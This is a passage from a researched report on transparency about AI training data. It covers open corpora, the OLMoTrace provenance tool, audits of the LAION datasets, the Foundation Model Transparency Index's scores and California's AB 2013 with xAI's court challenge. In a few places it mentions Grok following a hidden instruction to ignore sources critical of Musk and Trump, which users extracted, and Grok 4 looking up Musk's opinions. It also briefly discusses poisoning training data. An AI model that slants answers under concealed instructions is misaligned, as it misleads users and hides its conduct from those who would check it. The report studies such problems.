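*2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) explains that the developers of OLMo 2 released their post-training data, code and recipes. The Apertus team states that it trained its model to reflect constitutional values on controversial subjects. This is a deliberate bias, in the sense of a chosen preference, and readers can argue about it because the team disclosed it. Anthropic has similarly described the traits it rewards when Claude discusses politics, but outsiders cannot examine the corpus or the full training process to see what else shaped Claude's answers.

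The order is reversed for bias tests, where Reuel and colleagues gave the Allen Institute's reporting an average score of 0.5, against 1.22 for Anthropic and 1.47 for OpenAI. These scores measure how much detail a developer published, not how fair its models are, and they predate Olmo 3. Still, a buyer who wanted to know how a model treats different groups would have learned more from the closed companies' documents. Anyone can run such tests on the openly released models, but a school or small business is unlikely to.

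### Tracing an answer to its training text

When a training corpus is open, readers can also start from a model's answer and search the corpus for its sources. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that does this for the Allen Institute's models across trillions of tokens.

*Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) explains how the tool works. It finds the longest stretches of an answer that also occur word for word in the training data, then ranks the documents containing them by how well they match the answer's wording. The search is fast because it uses a suffix array, an index that lists every position in the corpus in alphabetical order of the text that begins there. Each step halves the part still to search, so a trillion positions take about 40 steps, and doubling the corpus adds only one more.

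If a model repeats a party slogan in an answer about Chinese politics, the tool could show the reader which training documents contain the slogan, including those on a machinery manufacturer's website. This would restore some of the source information that a chatbot's answer removes.

A match does not prove that the document caused the answer. A common phrase may occur in thousands of documents, and the model might have produced it without any one of them. The tool also misses text that the model has reworded. When researchers renamed the variables in computer code, the tool fell 30 to 45 percentage points behind a rival method at ranking the right source near the top, for passages longer than 15 tokens. Each changed name broke a long match into short pieces that many documents share. Prejudice against a dialect would be even harder to trace, because a model can rate a writer as lazy without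 repeating any sentence from its training data.

### Which documents would have revealed the three biases

The table applies the main types of disclosure to the cases of state-controlled media, dialect prejudice and Grok's instruction to ignore certain sources.

| Bias | Model card | Datasheet | Open corpus | Published system prompt | Outside audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Source bias:** state-controlled media in the training data | Only if the developer compared answers across languages | Partly. It names sources, but official wording also appears on unrelated sites | Yes. Researchers can search for the wording, though not measure its effect on answers | No. The bias arises in training | Partly. It shows the gap between languages but not its cause |
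| **Covert stereotype:** prejudice against a dialect | Only if the developer tested dialects. Results for named groups may look fine | Hardly. It may warn of stereotypes in the data but cannot show what the model learned | Partly. It contains the stereotyped text, but not the model's reaction to dialect | No. Nobody wrote the prejudice down | Yes, if the auditor gives the model matched texts in both dialects |
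| **Hidden instruction:** ignoring sources critical of Musk and Trump | No. Cards describe the model, and the company can change its instructions at any time | No. The instruction is not part of the dataset | No, for the same reason | Yes, if it is complete and matches the prompt in use | Sometimes. Users extracted this one, but an auditor can miss a brief change |

The entries for model cards depend on what the developer chose to test. If a developer ran the dialect test and published the results, that entry would become a plain "yes".

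The outside audit column is the only one without a "no" or "hardly", but an audit works best in combination with the other approaches. For example, Waight and colleagues used an open corpus to help explain what they had found in closed models.

### The audits of the LAION datasets

Publishing a corpus also exposes its creator to criticism. LAION, a German non-profit organisation, published huge collections of links to web images, paired with captions, which developers used to train image generators. *Multimodal datasets* (Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe, 2021) examined LAION-400M, a collection of about 400 million such pairs, and found pornography, images of rape, racist slurs and demeaning stereotypes. A follow-up, *Into the LAIONs Den* (2023), looked for hateful content in LAION-400M and in the English part of its much larger successor, LAION-5B. It also cites a finding that 700 million pairs,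 nearly 30% of the English part, were duplicates.

The most serious discovery was that LAION-5B included child sexual abuse material. *Who's in and who's out?* (2024) recounts that a researcher named Thiel identified thousands of such images, partly by comparing hashes, which are digital fingerprints used to recognise known images. LAION withdrew the dataset in December 2023 and released a cleaned version in 2024. *Unmasking LAION-5B* (2026) uses the cleaned version to study the balance of age, gender and race among the people in the images.

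These audits are a strong argument for openness because outsiders found illegal and harmful material that the dataset's creators had missed, and the creators then removed it. The usual documents would not have been enough to find it. A truthful datasheet could have warned that images from the open web may be offensive, but it would not have identified the illegal ones.

However, critics could find the faults in LAION's dataset only because LAION had published it. Birhane and colleagues point out that OpenAI trained CLIP, its model for matching images with text, on a dataset that outsiders could not inspect. Independent researchers therefore cannot tell whether that dataset had the same faults. It still affected LAION's dataset, because LAION used CLIP to decide which images matched their captions well enough to keep. *Who's in and who's out?* describes constructed examples in which this kind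 of filter would accept a racist or misogynist caption and reject a harmless one.

A company deciding whether to publish its corpus could reasonably conclude from this that keeping it private is safer. The illegal images would be just as harmful in a closed dataset, but the company would avoid a scandal. As long as only some developers publish their data, the public will hear most about the faults in published datasets and may wrongly infer that closed ones have fewer. Readers deciding which developers to trust should therefore ask whether anyone could have found the same fault in a closed dataset before counting it against an open one.

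### Corpora too large to read

A more basic objection is that even willing developers cannot describe a modern corpus. Dolma, the open corpus that the Allen Institute built for its first OLMo models, has three trillion tokens. A person reading 250 words a minute without a break would need about 17,000 years to finish it. Datasheet questions suit a collection of face photographs, one of the examples Gebru and colleagues used, because its creators could look at every item. For a corpus of Dolma's size, an answer such as "web pages in English" is true but nearly useless.

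But nobody needs to read a whole corpus to estimate what is in it. If a share *p* of the documents has some property, an estimate from *n* documents chosen at random will, 95% of the time, be off by no more than about

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

About 1.64% of the Chinese documents in CulturaX match the wording of state-controlled media. A random sample of 10,000 documents would be enough to estimate that share as between roughly 1.4% and 1.9%, whether the corpus held a million documents or a trillion. At a minute per document, one person could check the sample in about a month of full-time work.

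Random sampling is unlikely to find very rare material. A few thousand illegal images among more than five billion is less than one in a million, so a sample of 10,000 would have less than a 1% chance of including any. Thiel found them by searching for known images. Search tools can cover an entire corpus, as OLMoTrace does, but only for things that someone already knows how to recognise. Random sampling complements them because it can reveal common problems that nobody was looking for.

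Developers of open corpora have made it easier to examine training data. *Dolma* (2024) describes how the team built the corpus and tested it by training a model on it. The team also released its data tools. But sampling or searching a corpus doesn't reveal who wrote the pages, so figures for groups such as women or speakers of a dialect remain rough estimates.

A company that keeps its corpus closed can use the same methods and publish the figures with margins of error, but readers would have to trust the company's figures unless an outside auditor could also sample the corpus.

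## What developers disclose and why they hold back

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by researchers at Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT, scores AI companies on how much they tell the public. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that 13 companies scored an average of 40.69 out of 100 in the December 2025 edition. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's three editions, while xAI and the image-generator company Midjourney each scored 14. Training data was among the subjects companies disclosed least about.

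### How the index works

The index consists of 100 yes-or-no questions, called indicators. Of these, 34 cover the resources that go into a model, 30 cover the model itself and 36 cover its use after release. Each indicator has a written standard for a sufficient answer and an example of such an answer. A company's score is the number of its answers that meet the standard, so an organisation chart of the team behind the model counts as much as a breakdown of the training data by language.

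The researchers asked 23 companies to report on their most important model, and seven did. For six others, including Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI, the team wrote the reports from public documents, using an AI agent to help with the search. Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia were among those that declined, and the index does not score them. Two researchers scored each answer separately, agreed in 89.4% of cases and settled the rest by discussion. Companies could then correct or add to their answers, and scores rose by almost ten points on average. A score therefore depends partly on how much work a company puts in.

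Twenty indicators concern data, of which 12 cover how the company acquired it, three cover how the company processed it and five cover its properties. The table lists them all, with the results for Google's Gemini 2.5, Anthropic's Claude 4 and OpenAI's o3. The scores come from the *Google Transparency Report*, the *Anthropic Transparency Report* and the *OpenAI Transparency Report*, all from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM).

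| What the company must disclose | Google | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Acquisition:** all methods of acquiring data | no | yes | no |
| Five largest public datasets | no | no | no |
| Name of its web crawler and how sites can opt out | yes | yes | yes |
| Its own products whose user data it trains on | no | no | no |
| How it tells those users | yes | yes | no |
| Five largest sources of licensed data | no | no | no |
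| What it pays for licensed data | no | no | no |
| Five largest sources of new data made by people | no | no | no |
| Instructions to the people who make it | no | no | no |
| Their pay, location and protections | no | no | no |
| Models that generate synthetic data | yes | no | no |
| Purpose of the synthetic data | yes | no | no |
| **Processing:** all methods, such as filters | no | no | no |
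| Purpose of each method | yes | no | no |
| How each method works | no | no | no |
| **Properties:** amount of data | no | no | no |
| Share of each language | no | no | no |
| Share of each subject or type of source | no | no | no |
| Outside organisations with access to the data | no | no | no |
| Enough detail for others to rebuild the dataset | no | no | no |
| **Points out of 20** | **5** | **3** | **1** |

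The standards are fairly strict. Google described several kinds of training data but lost the first point partly because it introduced them with "for example", so a reader could not tell whether the list was complete.

IBM received all 20 points. According to Stanford CRFM's *IBM Transparency Report*, the company estimates that 80% of its non-code documents are in English, 2.3% in French and 0.19% in Arabic. It puts finance and business at 40% of the documents and news and politics at 10%. It names four suppliers of licensed data and an outside auditor, Schellman, that has access to the training data. Five of the 20 points were easy to earn because they covered practices that did not apply to IBM. For instance, IBM does not train on its customers' prompts, so it has no such use to explain.

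On average, the 13 companies earned 31% of the points for data acquisition and 15% of those for data properties. Eight earned nothing for data properties. The other five all stated the amount of data, but only IBM and Writer, a startup that sells models to businesses, earned more than that one point. At least 11 of the 13 therefore did not publish an adequate breakdown by language. Meta had reported how little Chinese was in Llama 2's training data, but for Llama 4 it earned only one point for data properties, for stating the amount of data.

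### The fall from 58 to 41

The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, and much of its sharp fall in 2025 came from changes to the indicators and scoring standards. The researchers introduced 55 new indicators in 2025, adapted 36 from old ones and left only nine unchanged. Some standards became stricter. In 2024 a company could earn a point with any clear description of several capabilities, while in 2025 it had to list the capabilities it had specifically trained for. Other standards became easier to meet. For example, companies had to name only their five largest sources of each kind of data instead of all of them.

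The set of companies also changed. The four newcomers (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) averaged 21.5. The scores of the nine companies in both editions fell by only five or six points on average, compared with 17 for the index as a whole. Some changed much more. IBM rose by 31 points and Writer by 16, while Meta fell by 29 and Mistral, a French developer, by 37.

The share of invited companies that agreed to prepare a report fell from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). Mistral, for example, prepared its own report in 2024 but not in 2025. This matters because companies sometimes use their reports to release information that was not public before, and the reports that researchers wrote scored only about half as high as those that companies wrote.

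Companies that gave an answer in 2024 and withheld it in 2025 are better evidence of a retreat. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, had said its corpus contained 1.2 trillion tokens but gave no figure for its newer model. OpenAI had named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider and then stopped naming one. Meta stopped disclosing the instructions it gave to people who create training data, and such instructions can be a source of bias. It had published a technical report on Llama 2 but, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), none on Llama 4.

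Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, although it had promised at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to make its models' capabilities and limitations public. A spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that the model had gone through testing before its release. Google published the card later, so for a time people used the model without the document that should have described its limits.

No 2026 edition of the index appears to be out as of early December 2026, so it is hard to say whether companies have improved overall. The version by Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2026) in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* is the 2025 edition. Company leaders have promised more transparency. Ritchie (2026), in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, quotes OpenAI's Sam Altman as wanting to be "extremely transparent" and Anthropic's Dario Amodei as writing that "the public deserves to know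 what is going on". She suggests that companies start by publishing how much computing power they used to train each model, a figure they already have.

### What a high score leaves open

IBM's score of 95 measures what it publishes, and its models could still be biased. For example, IBM earned a point for explaining its filters. Some of them follow the Gopher rules, which Lucy and colleagues had found to remove more pages from some regions than from others. No indicator requires pass rates by group, so IBM could earn full marks for data without calculating them. Its percentages for languages and subjects also describe the documents before the final mixing, so the model may have learned from different proportions.

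The index covers tests for risks. In that part of its report, IBM gives an older Granite model a score of 0.85 for discrimination on a test called ATTAQ, where higher is better. A reader can compare this with the model's 0.81 for leaking personal data, but cannot tell from the score whether the model treats a writer of African American English fairly.

In *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, Orr (2026) makes a similar objection to laws that require summaries of training data. A company can list what its data contains and leave out the practices, standards and reasons that shaped it. The three indicators on processing partly address this objection because they cover what each filter does and why the company uses it.

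Stanford's AI centres have partnerships with Google and with IBM, the ranking's top scorer. Wan and colleagues disclose these partnerships and state that they did not affect the results. Readers can check the scoring themselves, because the answers and the reasons for each score are public.

### Competition

OpenAI described the filter for GPT-3 in enough detail for researchers to reconstruct it. But in its March 2023 report on GPT-4, it withheld the model's size, the computing power used and how the dataset was built, citing competition and safety. In the 2025 index, Anthropic usually explains withholding information by calling it "proprietary", a reason it gives for 27 of the 100 indicators.

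The argument that disclosure would help competitors is a serious one. A rival can buy the same chips, but finding out which data makes a good model takes long and expensive experiments. The Olmo team, for example, trained many small models to choose its data mixture. IBM estimates that its Granite 3 8B model cost $10 million, of which $4 million went on data processing and only $2 million on the final training run. If a company published its exact recipe, competitors would get the results of that work for free. Google adds that facts that look harmless alone can reveal a company's approach when a rival combines them.

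The argument that disclosure helps competitors is strongest for exact data mixtures and filter code. It is weaker for a rounded figure, such as the share of Chinese text, from which users could learn something about a model's likely gaps but competitors could copy little. It hardly applies to bias tests on a finished model, because a rival can buy access and run the tests itself. One question in xAI's challenge to California's disclosure law is whether descriptions of training data qualify for trade-secret protection.

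IBM, AI21 Labs and Writer show that a company can disclose a good deal and stay in business. But none of them leads in model capability, so their example doesn't show what OpenAI or Anthropic would lose by disclosing as much.

### Copyright

A developer that publishes its data sources makes it easier for copyright owners to sue. In 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a lawsuit brought by a group of authors. The judge had already ruled that training a model on books was fair use, which US copyright law permits, but that building a library from pirated copies was not. A developer that considers its training entirely lawful may still prefer to publish nothing, because even a successful defense costs money. Wan and colleagues name the pending copyright cases as one reason companies are so secretive about data.

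Lawsuits can also force companies to disclose what they would not publish. The proceedings in *Bartz* revealed that Anthropic had downloaded millions of books from pirate libraries. A standard description of training data would not have shown this. The Claude 4 system card, for instance, mentions "publicly available information on the Internet", but an author can't tell from that whether the company used a particular book.

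Lawsuits, however, are a slow and narrow way to find bias. Lawyers in a copyright case look for copied works and have little reason to ask how much of a dialect a filter removed. Courts often keep documents obtained in a lawsuit confidential, and a settlement ends the inquiry before a trial can reveal more.

Fear of copyright claims cannot explain all the secrecy about data, because companies are also silent about data they have paid for. Only IBM named its suppliers of licensed data. Some contracts may forbid disclosure, but a company can still earn the index's point on payment by saying so, as IBM did about its contract with one supplier, Webhose. Anthropic called the information proprietary, without claiming that its contracts forbade disclosure, and added that naming suppliers would not necessarily make development more responsible.

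The fear of lawsuits is real, but it is a poor justification for secrecy when a company has taken works unlawfully, because the secrecy keeps the owners from making a valid claim. A company that acted lawfully has a better reason for secrecy, particularly while courts are still deciding what the law permits.

### Privacy

Training data contains people's names, posts and sometimes their conversations with a chatbot. Publishing a whole corpus would expose all of this to more people. Even a detailed list of sources could do harm, because it would show people which private documents they could try to extract from the model, as Waight and colleagues did with party slogans.

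These are good reasons not to publish a corpus that includes private material, but they do not apply to the share of each language or the total number of tokens, which reveal nothing about any individual. A company can also let an auditor inspect the data under a duty of confidentiality, as IBM does.

Privacy can also be a reason to disclose. People cannot object to the use of their conversations if they do not know which products supply the training data. Google says in its privacy policy whether it trains on account holders' data, but it declined to tell the index's researchers which products supply the most. Wan and colleagues also found that the privacy policies of Alibaba, Amazon, Google, Meta and xAI, among others, do not explain whether and how the company removes a user's data from the training corpus when the user asks the company to delete it.

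### Manipulation of the training data

Google most often cites security, warning that detailed reporting would help attackers poison the training data, which means planting text that changes how a model behaves. Anyone can put text on the web, and someone who knew which sites a developer used and how its filters worked could write pages likely to get through. The Llama experiment with scripted news is a reason to take this risk seriously, and a list of sources would help a government that wanted to influence chatbots deliberately.

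But attackers can start without such a list. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI all publish the names of their crawlers, and Anthropic points out that website owners can easily see when its crawler has visited. Website owners can therefore find out whether a developer is collecting their pages, but not whether those pages pass its filters.

The security argument also doesn't justify everything Google withholds. An attacker gains almost nothing from learning that a corpus is 5% Spanish, and Google gave no reason for not disclosing the amount of data or the languages. In a later summary of Gemini's training data, Google (2026) describes in general terms the kinds of websites it crawls, so it evidently considers some description safe. IBM discloses much more, including the thresholds of some filters, such as one that removes a page if more than 90% of it is bullet points. These thresholds would help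 an attacker more than a breakdown of languages would, which is a real drawback of IBM's openness.

Wan and colleagues offer a comparison from another part of the index. Google and Anthropic both describe how they protect their models against theft, although doing so could in principle help a thief. Both companies evidently accept that describing a security measure in general terms need not make it ineffective. The same could be true of a general description of their data.

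### Cost

Companies had four weeks to prepare their reports and could ask for up to two more. Employees had to collect answers from several teams and get approval to release them, and one company declined because its staff were too busy. Measuring bias, for example by calculating pass rates for each dialect, would take even more work.

The richest companies do not disclose the most, which suggests that cost is not the main obstacle. The startups Writer and AI21 Labs scored 72 and 66, while Google scored 41 and Meta 31. Some of the missing information would also be easy to publish. A developer has to know how many tokens it is training on and could state the number in one sentence. OpenAI prepared a report but answered 15 of the 20 data questions with "Not disclosed", giving no reason.

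### Reputation

After the LAION audits, a company could reasonably fear that disclosing a bias in its own model would bring bad press, while competitors with the same bias would get none.

The index contains some evidence that companies think this way. Twelve of the 13 companies published tests of their models' capabilities, but only four published tests of risks when they released the model. Good results on capability tests attract customers, but Wan and colleagues note that results on risks can make lawsuits more likely. Risks may also be harder to measure, so the gap does not prove that companies are hiding bad results.

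A company that discloses bias in its model can look worse than competitors that have the same fault but don't disclose it. Requiring every company to publish the same tests reduces this problem, because readers can then see the competitors' faults too. The risk of looking worse is a good reason not to expect one company to go first, but it is a poor argument against a common rule.

Ranking developers can put some pressure on them to disclose more. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all scored between 31 and 46, and Wan and colleagues suspect that large companies want to avoid the bottom of the table but see little benefit in reaching the top. The pressure is evidently weak, since xAI and Midjourney are at the bottom and earned no points for data acquisition or data properties.

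### Not knowing the data

Developers sometimes cannot disclose where their data came from or who wrote it because they do not know. Even IBM could not identify the language of 6.9% of its documents.

This is probably the most important reason for bias, because the problem would remain even if developers published every document they have. But it explains little of what the index found. Google and OpenAI did not claim ignorance in any of their answers on data, and a developer that has trained a tokenizer, filtered its text and chosen a mixture will usually know at least roughly which languages its data contains.

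A company can also disclose that it does not know something. The index gives a point for this on some questions, including the pay and working conditions of people who produce training data through a supplier. A similar statement about bias would be useful. If a model card said that the developer had never tested the model on different dialects, an employer would have a reason to check the model further before using it to screen applicants. The developer might hesitate to write this because readers would ask why it had not run the test.

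### Which companies disclose more

Comparing companies gives a rough test of these reasons. The table shows average scores on the two main groups of data indicators, calculated from the companies' results in the index. Each company is counted twice, once by who its customers are and once by how it releases its main model.

| Companies | Data acquisition | Data properties |
|---|---|---|
| **Customers** | | |
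| Mainly businesses: AI21 Labs, Amazon, IBM, Writer | 67% | 35% |
| Mainly consumers: Meta, Midjourney | 17% | 10% |
| Both: Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Mistral, OpenAI, xAI | 14% | 6% |
| **Release of the main model** | | |
| Open weights: AI21 Labs, IBM | 96% | 50% |
| Open weights: Alibaba, DeepSeek, Meta | 22% | 20% |
| Closed: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI, Writer, xAI | 18% | 5% |

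Companies that sell mainly to businesses disclose far more about how they acquire data than other companies do. Wan and colleagues attribute this to customers' needs. A bank that builds a product on a model takes on some of the model's legal and practical risks, so it wants to know about the training data, while someone who uses a chatbot at home can do little with the information. IBM makes openness part of its sales pitch. In an IBM article, Heiko Ludwig, who manages the company's data platforms, describes the message to customers as "Here is how the sausage is made".

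Developers that sell to businesses also have trade secrets and face risks from copyright law and data poisoning. If they still disclose more than other developers, that suggests these risks are tolerable when customers ask for the information. However, there are only four such companies, and one of them, Amazon, scored just 17% on data acquisition and zero on data properties. The three that disclose most may also have less to lose than the leading developers, or data that is less likely to get them sued. IBM, for example, removes material from sites known for piracy, which makes it safer to publish its sources.

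Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta release their models' weights, which already gives competitors a great deal, including the architecture. Yet they scored little higher than the closed developers on disclosing how they acquire data. DeepSeek scored 44% for disclosure about its computing but 17% for data acquisition. This suggests that companies that release their weights have particular reasons to be careful about data. Competition and copyright are the most likely reasons, but the scores don't show how much each matters.

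Wan and colleagues conclude from the wide range of scores that transparency depends mostly on how much each company values it, and less on industry-wide pressures. This may underestimate pressures that differ between companies. IBM's customers reward it for describing its data, but home users of ChatGPT or Gemini have no comparable influence and are also the least able to test a model for bias themselves.

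## California's training-data law and xAI's challenge to it

Since 1 January 2026, California's Assembly Bill 2013 (AB 2013) has required developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data. The law applies to IBM and to the most secretive companies in the transparency index, and it could have led the secretive ones to disclose much more about their data, but the first summaries were very general. xAI has still asked the courts to block the law, and an appeals court heard its case in November 2026.

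### Whom the law covers

Assemblymember Jacqui Irwin wrote the bill. It passed the Senate 38–0 and the Assembly 75–0, according to Tech Policy Press' *Time for California to Act on Algorithmic Discrimination*, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2024.

A developer must post the summary on its website before it offers a generative AI system, or a substantial update of one, to the public in California. The duty also covers free systems, and it applies retroactively to systems released since January 2022. As Popular AI (2026) explains in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, an update is substantial if it materially changes what the system does or how well it works, for instance through fine-tuning. The law has no exemption for small companies or for models whose weights anyone can download, so a small company that adapts an open model and offers the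 result to the public may have to post its own summary.

The law exempts three kinds of system: those used only to keep networks and information secure, those that only operate aircraft in the national airspace, and those built for national security or defence and available only to a federal body. It covers only generative AI, defined as AI that can generate "derived synthetic content" such as text, images or video, according to Pillsbury's *California Legislature Passes Generative AI Training Data Transparency Bill* (2024). A program that only gives job applicants a score would probably fall outside the law, but the developer of a chatbot that employers use to score applicants would have to publish a summary of its training data.

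AB 2013 sets no penalty of its own. The state would probably enforce it through California's Unfair Competition Law, and its Justice Department has asked for money from that law's fund to monitor compliance. In January, Sokhansanj (2026) noted in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* that the Attorney General had not yet explained how detailed a summary must be or taken action against anyone.

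### The twelve topics

The summary must address at least twelve topics. *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026) reproduces them from the court's order. The right-hand column shows what a reader could learn about bias from each.

| What the summary must address | What it could show about bias |
|---|---|
| Sources or owners of the datasets | Whose text the model learned from, if the developer names them |
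| How the datasets serve the system's purpose | Sometimes, why the developer wanted a kind of data |
| Number of data points, which may be a range | The size of the whole, but no group's share |
| Types of data points | Languages, if the developer chooses to mention them |
| Whether any data is under copyright, trademark or patent | Very little |
| Whether the developer bought or licensed the data | Whether paid suppliers contributed |
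| Whether it includes personal information | Very little |
| Whether it includes aggregate consumer information | Very little |
| Whether the developer cleaned or modified the data, and for what purpose | That filters exist, but not whose text they removed |
| When the developer collected the data | Which recent events and changes it misses |
| When the developer first used it | Very little |
| Whether development involved synthetic data | Whether another model's biases could have passed into this one |

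None of the twelve topics requires a developer to measure bias. The topic on data cleaning comes closest, but a developer that trained on the filtered version of C4 could truthfully write that it had removed pages with offensive words to make its model safer, without mentioning the filter's effect on African American Language.

Earlier drafts required more disclosure. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Artificial intelligence* (2024) shows that in April 2024 the bill required a description of each dataset and of any cleaning, with sample values from the data. By June, a "high-level summary of the datasets" had replaced the description of each dataset. The final law does not require sample values, and developers need only state whether they cleaned the data and why. Samples would have let readers see some of the text, and a description of the cleaning might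 have been detailed enough for researchers to test the filters.

### What supporters said about bias

The bill's supporters expected it to help against bias, although it contains no such requirement. Irwin's statement to the committees was about consumer confidence and did not mention bias. Elsewhere, she argued that disclosure could help guard against biased decisions by AI, according to San Jose Inside's *Legislative Battle with AI Industry Shifts to CA Senate*.

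The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Artificial intelligence* (2024), an analysis of the June draft, went further in its own comments, saying that openness about training data "helps identify and mitigate biases". It also reproduces a letter from the California Labor Federation, an alliance of unions that was worried about AI deciding whom to hire and wanted the public to be able to deal with "training data riddled with implicit and explicit biases". xAI later quoted that phrase in its challenge to the law.

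Industry groups opposed the bill. TechNet and its allies wanted it to cover only high-risk systems. Chamber of Progress warned that summaries could reveal business strategies, and that companies could not know what else they had to disclose if the list of topics was open-ended. xAI later raised both of Chamber of Progress's objections in its lawsuit.

### The summaries that companies posted

OpenAI's summary lists a few broad categories of data for its systems, including public material, data from partners, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. The company says it began collecting the data around 2018. The categories show that the trainers' preferences and the output of AI models may have influenced ChatGPT's answers, but not who the trainers were or how much each kind of data contributed.

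Anthropic's summary is also general, though Sokhansanj considers OpenAI's even more so. A reader could conclude that Anthropic is slightly more forthcoming, but greater disclosure is not evidence that Claude is fairer than ChatGPT.

Google's 2026 summary of Gemini's training data confirms that the model was trained on data from the open web. The summary describes the websites in general terms, which would not help someone looking for state-controlled media, because official wording also appears on ordinary business sites, as it did in the CulturaX dataset.

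xAI also names broad groups, including public internet data and material from third parties. A reader could not learn from these why Grok 4 tended to look up Musk's opinions.

Orr objects that such summaries don't let readers evaluate or compare how training data might affect particular groups. This is a serious weakness in a law meant to build consumer confidence. OpenAI's list of broad categories would be the same no matter how its filters treated a dialect, so it gives nobody good reason to trust ChatGPT more.

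### xAI's lawsuit

xAI sued California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, on 29 December 2025 and posted its summary the next day. In January it asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that would stop the state from enforcing the law while the case continues. To get one, xAI had to show that it was likely to win. Judge Jesus Bernal of the federal district court refused on 4 March 2026.

xAI did win one preliminary point. California had argued that the company had no standing to sue, since nobody had threatened it. Bernal disagreed, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026), because xAI clearly did not want to disclose any more than it had, and the state would not promise to leave it alone.

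### The trade-secret claim

The Fifth Amendment forbids the government to take private property for public use without paying for it. The Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that such property can include trade secrets. In *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), xAI claims that its data sources, the size of its datasets and its data-cleaning methods are trade secrets. As an example, it says many developers might take legal texts from the courts' own websites, but one that also used a less obvious source, such as the legal website Justia, might train a better model. Rivals that learned of the source could use it too.

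The company makes this claim in two forms. The first is a *per se* taking, in which the government appropriates property, such as land for a road. xAI argues that property in a trade secret consists of the right to keep others from knowing it, so a law that makes the owner publish the secret takes all of that property.

The second form is a regulatory taking, in which a rule interferes too much with property that the owner keeps. Courts consider how much money the owner loses, what the owner could reasonably have expected when investing, and what public purpose the rule serves. xAI began developing models in the spring of 2023, several months before the bill existed, and argues that it had every reason to expect protection for its secrets. It adds that disclosure would mainly benefit competitors, because they have the expertise to use the information and ordinary users do not.

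California answers that the law requires only high-level descriptions, and that xAI has not identified a specific secret it would have to publish. Bernal also found the claim too general. He accepted that information about datasets could be a trade secret, but xAI had conceded that many AI companies use overlapping data, and it had not alleged that its own datasets were unique, unusual in size or distinctively cleaned. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes his complaint about the company's "generalizations and hypotheticals". The Justia example is one of those hypotheticals, since xAI never states that it uses the site.

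Hattingh (2026), in *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*, knows of no successful *per se* claim over trade secrets. He points out that a developer can disclose that it filters its data without revealing the rule it uses. The regulatory claim is more plausible, partly because the law is retroactive. California can argue that disclosure is a condition of doing business in the state, but Grok-1 and Grok-2 were already public when Newsom signed the bill, so xAI could not have avoided the condition by staying out of the market. AB 2013 also lacks a provision found in SB 53, another Californian AI law, that lets companies remove trade secrets from what they publish. In California's favor, the state has long required disclosures about products such as cleaning fluids and cookware, and in 2023 no established rule protected summaries of AI training data.

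xAI's own summary makes the claim harder to sustain. In a footnote to its motion, the company states that the summary does not reveal its trade secrets. If California accepts that summary, xAI has complied with the law and lost nothing. Its case therefore depends on the state demanding more, which it had not done. Sokhansanj makes a related point about OpenAI and Anthropic: if the Attorney General considers their summaries sufficient, xAI would have to explain why something similar would harm it alone. The vaguer a summary the law allows, the weaker the claim that publishing it destroys a secret. xAI replies that even a partial account of its sources could tell rivals what to collect. This may be true of a named supplier, but a rival gains nothing from learning that Grok was trained on public internet data.

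California has the opposite problem. The more its lawyers stress how little detail the law requires, the harder it is to show that the summaries are useful to consumers, which matters a good deal for the next claim.

### The compelled-speech claim

The First Amendment limits the government's power to compel speech as well as to restrict it, and this protection extends to companies. Whether the law stands depends largely on how strictly a court reviews it. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) describes three tests, two of them named after Supreme Court cases.

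| Test | When it applies | What the state must show |
|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | By default, when a law dictates what someone must say | A compelling interest and a law narrowly tailored to it; laws rarely survive |
| *Central Hudson* | Commercial speech | A substantial interest that the law directly advances, with no more regulation than necessary |
| *Zauderer* | Factual and uncontroversial commercial disclosures, though courts disagree about how many | A reasonable relation to a substantial interest and no undue burden; most laws survive |

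xAI wanted strict scrutiny. It argued that AB 2013 dictates the content of its speech and that the exemptions for aircraft and defence favour some viewpoints over others. It also argued that California wanted to expose data it considers biased and so influence what Grok says. As evidence it quoted the words about "implicit and explicit biases".

Bernal replied that those words came from the Labor Federation, not from any legislator or the law itself. He was right about the phrase, but Irwin had also expressed the hope of reducing bias. His better argument was that AB 2013 does not regulate or censor a model because of its data. A company can comply with the law even if it trains its model on slanted text.

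He then found that the summaries were probably commercial speech, even though they are not advertisements, because they give people information about a product they might use. For example, someone might want to know whether a model had learned from certain medical data before relying on its answers. Others might avoid a model because they think its data is politically biased. Bernal considered this only one of many possible reasons, but one that consumers are "entitled to consider".

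xAI had relied on *X Corp. v. Bonta*, in which the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, blocked a Californian law on social media in 2024. That law required platforms to report on how they moderated categories of content such as hate speech, racism and misinformation. The court suggested that the state could have made companies disclose their existing policies. But these reports also made them address bitterly disputed political subjects in categories that the state had chosen, so the court did not treat them as commercial speech and applied strict scrutiny.

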